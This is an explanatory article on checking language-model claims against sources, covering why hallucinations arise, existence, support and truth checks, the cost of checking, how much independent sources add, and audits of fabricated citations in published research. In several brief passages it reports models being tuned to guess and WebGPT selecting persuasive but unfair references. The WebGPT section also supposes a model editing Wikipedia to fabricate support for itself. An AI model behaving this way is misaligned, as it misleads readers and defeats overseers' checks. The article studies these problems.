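# Fact-checking AI claims against sources: when it is cheap and when it is not

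## What it means to check a claim against a source

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true, usually by comparing it with documents the checker already trusts. Newspapers and book publishers check statements before printing them, and organisations such as PolitiFact check politicians' public statements. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the practice has spread to the output of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage or answer a question.

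These programs often supply references with their answers, so a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the source. The reference helps only if the source exists, supports the sentence and is itself correct. References had all these problems before AI. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources cited in medical articles may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

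### Why language models produce false statements and invented references

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to give high probability to text that resembles what people write. This works well where there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training text lacked a person's birthday can still produce a date in the right format, but 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

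Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They use the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text to estimate how much the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about that share. If a fifth of birthday facts occur only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

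Their more general proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a sorter that receives an even mixture of valid and erroneous statements and has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as one: count as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that wrote few errors would therefore also sort well, and where good sorting is impossible, as with arbitrary dates, the writing must go wrong too. Roughly,

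error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − small corrections.

The corrections are small when errors far outnumber valid answers and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The proof also assumes that this text contains no mistakes. Real training text contains many, so real models should do worse.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn a model that continues text into a dependable assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so developers who tune a model for high scores tune it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is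 the confidence threshold for answering. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent confident.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this statistical account alongside two others. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and the other attributes hallucination to post-training, where human raters reward answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable, giving the trivial counterexample of a question-and-answer database with a calculator that responds "I don't know" to anything it can't answer. Such a system makes no false statements, though few people would want to use it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language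 companion to the paper, acknowledges that some questions have no available answer but says a model can abstain from those.

References are prone to this kind of error because their format is regular (names, title, journal, year) but their content is arbitrary, and an obscure article's details may appear only a few times in the training text. The model may also retain part of a real reference and fill in the rest. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) proposes this mechanism, in which models distort real publications more than they invent references from nothing. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, treated invented references as the "model organism" of hallucination research because they are frequent and easy to recognise.

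All this describes a model that answers from memory, meaning from whatever its training left in its numerical parameters. With retrieval, a program fetches documents from a search engine or database and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This gives the model access to facts that its training text lacked, and it gives the reader something to look up. The model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing, and retrieval apparently doesn't stop it from inventing sources either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) documents made-up web addresses from models that had real search results in their input.

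A citation from such a system also doesn't prove that the model used the cited document to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes designs in which the model writes the answer first and software attaches sources afterwards. Even a model that writes its citations as it goes may answer from what it learned in training, then pick a document that contains the right word. In the paper's example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife.

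### One sentence, three checks

Suppose a model writes, "Velotrine halved the number of monthly migraine days in a trial of 412 adults," and cites a 2019 article by Hartmann in a neurology journal. The drug, the trial and Hartmann are fictitious, but sentences like this are common.

An existence check finds out whether the cited work is real. The checker searches a bibliographic database, an index of published works such as Crossref, OpenAlex or PubMed, for a record with the same title, author, journal and year. If neither Hartmann nor anyone else wrote the article, the reference is a fabricated citation. This check is attractive because it has a definite answer: "A cited reference exists or it does not" (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*).

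Studies define a hallucinated reference differently, so their counts do not measure quite the same thing. Hartmann's article might be real, for example, but the model may have added a second author who had nothing to do with it. *CiteAudit* (2026) classes a reference as hallucinated when no authoritative record matches all its essential fields, so the extra author could be enough for it to count. Zhao and colleagues look only for non-existent titles, so they would not count it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) accepts missing details but not verifiably fabricated ones.

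The effort of checking also varies. *HALLMARK* (2026) ranks false references by how much work a person must do to detect them. A made-up DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles) takes one lookup. A real DOI attached to the wrong title takes a comparison of several fields, and a title one or two words away from a real one takes close reading. An empty search result doesn't prove that a source is invented, because no database is complete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an AI agent that could not find a court opinion in CourtListener, a free collection of American case law, but then found a federal court filing that quoted it. The agent rightly declined to call the citation invented.

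If Hartmann's article exists, the next step is the support check, which tests whether the cited source supports the sentence that cites it. The checker opens the article and reads that 412 adults took part and that their migraine days fell from ten a month to eight. The reference passed the existence check but fails the support check. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, which Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, define as a reference that does not support the authors' claim.

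Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define support precisely in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*." The sentence must first be able to stand alone, so "he was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports this sentence, even though the reader has to calculate his age.

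It also helps to split a sentence into atomic claims, each stating a single fact that a checker can test separately. The velotrine sentence contains at least two, the number of adults and the size of the effect, and the source supports only the first. In a similar example, *SEVA* (2026) checks a claim of "500 participants from 12 countries" against a source with 500 volunteers from eight nations and judges the whole claim "not attributable". *Dr.Credit* (2026) would give a partial score to a claim with one supported and one unsupported part. The person who designs the check therefore has to decide whether a partly supported sentence counts as an error.

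Some easier tests can be mistaken for checking whether a source supports a claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) distinguishes two of them: whether the link opens, and whether the page is on the same topic as the claim. Hartmann's article would pass both, since it is online and is about velotrine and migraine.

In another version of the story, Hartmann does report a halving of migraine days in 412 adults, so the sentence passes the existence check and the support check. But somebody on Hartmann's team had swapped the labels of the drug group and the placebo group, and velotrine does nothing for migraine. The sentence is false because its source is wrong. Only a truth check, which tests whether the claim itself is true, can reveal this. It requires more than the cited article, such as a retraction notice or a larger trial with the opposite result. A source whose content shows that the claim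 is false is called counter-evidence.

A support check is designed to ignore errors in the source itself. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures, and *Dr.Credit* instructs its model to ignore source authority. The September 2025 text of the paper by Kalai and colleagues contains a small error of this kind. It gives the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A claim that cites the paper for the figure of 2 would pass the support check and still be wrong.

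A model may also attach a fabricated citation to a true sentence. Finding that the cited source does not exist discredits the citation, but it does not show whether the claim is true. A full check follows the chain from the claim to the citation, the source passage and the reliability of the source. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark audits the whole chain.

### How a check runs, and who does what

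*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. With reading and human review added as separate steps, the process is usually to extract the claim, search for evidence, read it, judge the claim, and send doubtful cases to a person.

Editors used to extract claims by hand. In an automated system, a language model picks out the statements that evidence could settle, splits them into atomic claims and drops the rest. Guo and colleagues give two examples of statements that would be dropped. Nobody can collect evidence for "I woke up at 7 am today", and "cubist art is beautiful" is subjective.

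A search program then sends queries to a database or a search engine. In the simplest systems, the query is little more than the claim itself. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate system in which one AI agent plans what type of source each point needs and another searches and compares the results. For velotrine, a sensible plan would start with PubMed and a register of clinical trials.

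Reading means going from a list of search results to the relevant passage. Software downloads the page or PDF, and a language model or a person finds the lines about migraine days. Many checks stop at this step because the article is behind a paywall.

The model compares the claim with the passage and assigns a label, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" to "true" because the system often has not assessed the evidence itself. Most systems accept a source, such as Wikipedia or the top results of a search engine, without checking it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states explicitly that the evidence is assumed to be factual and therefore needs to be trustworthy. Establishing whether a source is trustworthy is a separate problem.

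A person checks the claims that remain doubtful. *Testing Our Foundations* classed a reference as hallucinated only after careful, repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference contained verifiably fabricated details. A person who receives only the verdict "refuted" has to start the check again, which is one reason why *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from automated tools, lists generating explanations among the main tasks of such a system. Guo and colleagues add that showing the evidence is a weak explanation unless the system also shows how it got from the evidence to the verdict.

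Some systems check claims without a person. SAFE, the checker in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, send queries to Google Search and decide whether the results support each fact.

### Verification cost

Verification cost is the money, computing and human time needed to reach a verdict on a claim at a stated accuracy. Detecting a made-up DOI takes one lookup. Guo and colleagues give a much harder example, Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and his predecessors none. To check it, a journalist has to find job figures for two presidencies, weigh the reliability of each source and choose a fair starting date for the comparison. Work of this kind can take a professional hours or days.

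The words "at a stated accuracy" are needed because a check can be made as cheap as one likes if its accuracy is ignored. Suppose two references in a list of 100 are fabricated. A program that approves everything costs nothing and is right 98 times out of 100, but it is useless because it misses both fabrications. A program that flags everything catches both, but someone then has to clear 98 false positives, which are genuine references (or, in other settings, true claims) wrongly flagged. A price is therefore hard to interpret without two error rates, the share of bad items the check approves and the share of good items it flags. False positives also raise the total price because a person has to review them.

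A document existed that could settle the velotrine claim, but this isn't true of every claim. A synthesized claim combines several sources and isn't stated outright in any of them. For example, a model might rank velotrine against four older drugs using nine separate trials. It may mix up which result belongs to which drug, an error that *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) calls mistaken synthesis. A novel claim is one that no independent source has yet confirmed or denied, such as the outcome of a trial that ended last week. A contested claim is one on which credible sources disagree, so the verdict can depend on which of them the search finds. If a language model also wrote the source, the claim and source may agree only because both contain the same mistake. The checker then no longer has independent sources, meaning sources whose errors do not come from one another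 or from a common origin.

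## Theoretical arguments about the cost of checking and the need for trust

Many problems are much harder to solve than to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because it only requires multiplying them. Cook argues that, for the same reason, generative AI's unreliability matters less where an answer is far easier to check than to produce.

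The AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the gap between how hard a task is to do and how easy it is to check. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. His example closest to fact-checking is BrowseComp, a set of questions that can require searching hundreds of websites to answer. Given a proposed answer, a checker can search for it directly and see whether it fits the question.

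Wei doesn't think all tasks are like this. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as much work to check as to do, and some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking is one of his examples, because verifying every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it. Another is a new diet. Anyone can propose "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

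Wei connects the essay example with Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated the law in January 2013, just after watching the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a television talk show. The law is an adage, so the factor of ten shouldn't be read as a measurement.

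The two asymmetries are compatible because Wei's sudoku and BrowseComp examples compare checking with finding a right answer, while Brandolini compares it with saying something that may well be wrong. A BrowseComp question might take hours to solve, minutes to check and seconds to guess. A language model that answers from memory can produce a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so checking may take much less work than research but still much more than generating the answer.

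The relevant comparison depends on who is checking. A reader who would otherwise do the research can save time even with an unreliable model. Suppose the research takes time R, an accurate check takes time c, and the model is right with probability p. Asking the model first takes c every time, plus R when the answer is wrong, for an average of c + (1 − p)R. This is less than R whenever c is less than pR. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, asking it first saves time on average when the check takes less than 80 percent as long as the research.

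For journal editors, by contrast, other people decide how much there is to check. Martin Monperrus points out that AI can now generate a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes reviewers hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", so he proposes automating the checking too.

Preparation can also make checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and that a good set of test cases spares a programmer from reading the code. Bibliographic databases similarly make it easier to check whether a source exists. No comparable database lists every statement that each article supports, which is one reason why checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work.

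Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have answers that everyone agrees on and that a program can verify within seconds, many at a time and with little noise. It also helps if the program can rank the answers by quality. Checking whether a reference exists meets most of these conditions. Checking the effect of a diet takes too long, and people disagree about the answer when a claim is contested. If Wei is right, developers will first get rid of the errors that are easy to detect, and the remaining errors will increasingly be hard to detect. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, nearly all of which were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely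 to become popular.

### A formula for the cost

A simple formula, devised here for illustration, shows where the money goes when a program checks a long text and passes doubtful claims to people:

total cost = N × (e + s + r) + N × q × h

N is the number of claims, and e, s and r are the average costs per claim of extraction, search and reading (including the program's verdict). The share of claims that go to a person is q, and h is the cost of the person's work on each of those claims.

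Suppose a report contains 100 claims and the program spends five cents on each, or $5 in all. It sends 10 percent of them to a person who earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per claim. Those ten claims cost another $100, so people account for about 95 percent of the total. Halving the price of computing would save $2.50, while halving the share of claims sent to people would save $50. These figures are invented, and later sections report measured costs, but people will account for most of the cost whenever their time costs far more than the program's and the share of claims sent to them isn't tiny.

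Checking a synthesized claim first requires more searching and reading. To check the ranking of velotrine against older drugs, the program has to find and read nine articles. If the claim then goes to a person, h also increases. At ten minutes per article, the review takes an hour and a half and costs $90.

When a claim is novel, the program may keep searching for a source that does not exist. The claim eventually goes to a person, so q, the probability that a human check is needed, approaches 1. If nobody has the evidence yet, h, the cost of that check, becomes the cost of producing the evidence, such as the cost of a clinical trial for a drug.

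A contested claim can look easy to check because the first source the program finds will seem to settle it. A fair check has to look for sources on both sides, which raises s and r, and then somebody has to weigh them, which raises q and h. Even then, they may have to conclude that the question is open.

The formula leaves out the effort of checking whether the sources are trustworthy. This would be difficult to include, because checking a source usually means consulting another source, which might need checking too.

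### Why every check ends in trust

A reader can check a source only against another source, an observation or a proof. Cook's factoring problem allows a proof, since anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right without trusting anyone else. A reader can find out whether a shop is open by looking. But a reader who doubts a drug trial can't go back and observe the patients. Comparing the journal article with the trial's entry in a public register is useful, but it requires trusting the people who filled in the register.

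In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Instead, he has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe them. Such appeals to authority can form a long chain, but Hardwig argues that the chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

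Hardwig argues that a layperson can check an expert only by asking other experts, so this dependence remains. A patient can ask several doctors about a cardiologist, for example, but then has to rely on those doctors. People can choose where to be independent, and a talented person might be able to do without any given expert, but someone who tried to do without all of them would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

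Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors, whose experiment recorded 47 events involving "charmed" particles. Improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups analysed the data, and one spent about 60 person-years on a third of it. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Scientists seldom repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks suspicious. Hardwig concludes that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority.

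Hardwig also claims, more controversially, that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not that what the expert says is true. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim and argues that one can accept the interdependence of experts without it. Hardwig's position oddly implies that the physicists had no evidence for the parts of their own article that they took from colleagues. A simpler view is that a reliable person's word is evidence because that person is more likely to assert something if it is true. The calculation below treats sources this way.

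Hardwig's argument implies that a fact-checker must eventually trust a source without checking it further. The quality of the check depends on whether the decision to stop there was reasonable.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig thought that a layperson could expose only the more obvious frauds. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice who knows too little to judge a question directly can decide between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar assessments, signs of bias, and the experts' past records.

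Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because much of what an expert says is "esoteric", which means that the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts less weight on quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Language models also write fluently, so readers have another reason to be careful about treating smooth answers as a sign of expertise.

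Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A novice in oncology can find out who paid for a study. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see, and it makes agreement within the field less informative.

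Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the best evidence, although judging it seems to require the knowledge that the novice lacks. He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea how it works. The novice can then give some trust to the people whom the astronomer trains or recommends. This partly answers Hardwig, since the trust is no longer blind. But checking records takes time, and Goldman admits that a juror, for example, can't investigate those of two rival witnesses.

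The same methods work for databases and websites. A checker can test a database on 200 references whose status is already known and then rely on it for others of the same kind. The test provides little evidence about kinds of claims that it didn't include, and novel claims may have no known answers to test with.

### When a second source adds nothing

Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, agreement among experts is the most tempting for a novice to use, because it only requires counting. He warns against counting people who repeat one another. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers are no more convincing than the guru alone. Similarly, a rumour heard from four people is no more convincing than a rumour heard from one, if all four got it from the same source.

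Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1:1. A source asserts a true claim of this kind with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1, so its assertion is nine times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the assertion multiplies the odds by nine, to 9:1, or a probability of 0.90. If a second, equally reliable source also asserts the claim, and its errors are independent of the first's, its assertion multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81:1.

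Now suppose the second source is a website that copies everything the first one publishes. Once the first source has made the claim, the copy will appear whether the claim is true or false, so the copy's ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same applies to a page that the AI system being checked wrote and would have written whether or not the claim was true.

| What the reader finds | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
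|---|---|---|
| One source | 9:1 | 0.90 |
| Two independent sources | 81:1 | 0.988 |
| One source and its copy | 9:1 | 0.90 |
| Only a page that the checked system would have written anyway | 1:1 | 0.50 |

The starting odds also matter. If nine out of ten claims of this kind are false, one such source raises the probability that the claim is true to only 0.50.

Goldman's own proof is more general and doesn't require the follower to copy everything. Call the two experts X and Y. When both believe a claim, the odds change by

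(how much more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true) × (how much more likely Y is to believe the claim if it is true, given that X believes it).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the last factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A website that reprints a random 40 percent of another site's articles fits this description, as does one that reprints them all.

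Many real sources are partly independent. Suppose a second page copies the first page half the time and otherwise does its own research, with the same reliability, and the reader can't tell which happened. Once the first page has made a claim, the second will make the same claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.55 if it is false. Its agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.90 to about 0.94, compared with 0.988 if the second page were fully independent. Goldman accepts that partial independence adds weight. Agreement from an expert who has looked for flaws in a colleague's argument and found none is stronger evidence than agreement from one who simply repeats it.

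John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts are independent unless they have a reason not to, which would let a novice count experts after all. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because two experts in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. On the web, the strength of this reply depends on how much sources copy from each other, which a later section discusses.

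Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. A follower's agreement does add something in at least one situation. The calculation above treats the first source's reliability as known, but if the reader is unsure of it and the follower chose that source after comparing its record with others, the choice is evidence that the source is reliable. A careful editor who reprints an article therefore gives the reader more evidence than a program that reprints everything.

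Coady concedes that Goldman's principle points to something important, and he explains it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people follow others' decisions instead of relying on their own information, so a large majority may rest on what the first few people knew. Coady ends with a qualified defence of deferring to the greater number. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, instead tests whether one should have expected the experts to agree before one heard their opinions. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared belief is worth only as much as one opinion. On this test, agreement between two laboratories that might easily have disagreed is strong evidence, whereas an automatic copy of a web page adds none.

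A fact-checker should therefore ask how each source came to make the claim. Finding that out can take longer than finding the source, and the formula above doesn't include that time.

### When the model picks its own references

When an AI system supplies the sources, instead of the checker choosing them, the reader sees only what the system selected. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early study of such a system, discusses the advantages and dangers of this. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, quote passages from the pages they found and write answers based on those passages. Human raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a second model to predict the raters' preferences. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the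 one with the highest predicted rating.

The references were there to help the raters. Nakano and colleagues found it very hard to judge whether arbitrary claims are true, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague. They instead had raters judge whether a set of sources supports a claim, which is much easier, and raters agree more often because they can be given a clear procedure.

The WebGPT researchers also saw that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, "even if those references do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence". They reported early signs of this, since WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It also sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, and they worried that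 citations made its answers look more authoritative than they were.

A supporting page can be much weaker evidence when a model has selected it for its support. Using the earlier numbers, suppose 20 independent pages address a claim, and each would assert it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. A model that searches for one supporting page will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but it will also find one about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the claim is false. A reader who sees only that page, and knows how the model picked it, should raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to just 0.53. If the supporting page had been picked at random, the reader should have raised it to 0.90. A reader who looked at all 20 pages would have little doubt either way, since about 18 would assert the claim if it were true and only about 2 if it were false.

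Nakano and colleagues expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. A judge who knows much more than the model may notice that an important study is missing, but one who is only as capable as the model has to repeat the search to find out what it left out, which takes about as much work as answering the question from scratch. WebGPT was already close to human ability on everyday questions, where raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

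Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as one remedy, with models learning to find evidence for and against a claim. An opponent with the same abilities could look for the missing study, so the judge would not have to. This works only if the counter-evidence exists and the opponent can reach it. The judge is also in the position of Goldman's novice, listening to two experts who may both know more.

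The researchers also considered a more extreme case, in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. WebGPT could not do this because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. A reader who found such an edit would be in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where a page appears to confirm the claim but leaves its probability at 0.50.

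## Audits of fabricated citations in published work

Bibliographic databases record most scholarly works, so a program can check whether millions of references exist without reading any articles. In *Phantom References*, which concerns papers that passed peer review at leading conferences, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) point out that language models can also put unsupported claims into polished scientific text, and that these claims are harder to assess.

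Zhao and colleagues consider science the best case for catching fabricated citations. It has databases, strong norms about citation and several layers of review, and careful scholars should almost never cite a work that doesn't exist. The team expects similar errors to be more common and harder to find in documents such as policy memos and clinical notes.

### An estimate from 111 million references

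Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers written since 2020. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints, manuscripts that authors post online before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, is a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and they sampled 10 percent of it.

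Their program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in local copies of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1 percent of the references. The remaining 4.9 percent were more than five million references. The researchers inspected some of them and found that most false alarms occurred because the reference pointed to something other than an academic work or because the program had extracted the title badly. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. Better title extraction and another search cut it to 1.54 percent.

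The program then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. It accepted a reference if the search returned a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second condition can accept fabricated references, because several papers can cite the same invented work.

The databases lack some real works, so Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of references that had no match before language models came into wide use. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. If, hypothetically, 0.5 percent of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9 percent had none in 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated citations would be 0.4 percent. The method estimates how many references are fabricated but does not identify them.

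| Collection | References examined | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 (apparently scaled up to the whole archive) |

From these trends, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Their data end in August, so the last four months are a projection and the total isn't precise to the last few digits. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, so the estimate depends heavily on one archive. Zhao and colleagues consider it a lower bound because their program allows for misspellings and checks only titles. But it would be too high if references had become harder to match for another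 reason, such as authors citing more works that the databases don't cover.

The fabricated references were spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10 percent of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think many authors are accepting a few bad suggestions from a language model without fully checking them.

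They also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Hallucinated citations were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, even though the moderators don't systematically check reference lists. An estimated 78.8 percent of non-existent citations still passed moderation.

To see whether journals do better, they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3 percent of the hallucinated citations remained. This figure covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it excludes any manuscripts that editors rejected over their references. It is good evidence that editing seldom removes a bad reference from an accepted paper, but it doesn't measure what share of all fabricated citations journals stop.

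### A count of confirmed cases

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of the open-access articles that PubMed Central published between January 2023 and February 2026. It defines a fabricated reference as one whose claimed title matches no existing publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this audit with one by Zhao and colleagues and describes how each worked.

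The articles contained about 125.6 million references. The researchers could verify 97.1 million of them by a DOI or a PubMed ID, the number that PubMed gives to each article. Their program looked up each identifier and compared its record with the reference. If the two disagreed, the program searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers used a language model to help screen out harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles, and validated results by hand. They counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

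Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the total as 4,406, apparently because two digits were swapped. It also reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. Of the affected papers, 91 percent had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Review articles had a 57 percent higher rate than other papers, which is worrying because doctors and researchers use them to learn what a body of studies shows.

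Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about the methods. Topaz and colleagues had validated their use of AI on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, objected that the team did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. He considers inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations a bigger problem than invented ones. Checking whether a cited work exists can't detect inaccuracy or bias.

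### Why the two audits disagree about PubMed Central

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. Comparing rates for 2025 is fairer than comparing these counts. Topaz and colleagues found an average of 1.4 fabrications per affected paper and verified about 39 references per paper. If those averages held in 2025, their rate of one affected paper in 458 means that about 0.008 percent of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27 percent is more than 30 times as high.

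Much of the gap probably arises because the audits could count different references. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23 percent of references that they could not verify by an identifier, while Zhao and colleagues searched by title and could count references without one. A reference invented by a model often has no DOI or one that leads nowhere, so the group that Topaz and colleagues left out may contain a large share of the fabrications. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article describes a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine apparently invented references, all with plausible DOIs that don't resolve. The commenter found it by searching for reference lists that name "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors.

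The audits also required different evidence. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a record that did not match and the databases did not contain its title. They then screened out cases with an innocent explanation. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level. Their total may therefore include some real articles whose titles a model had paraphrased, as well as references that became harder to match for other reasons.

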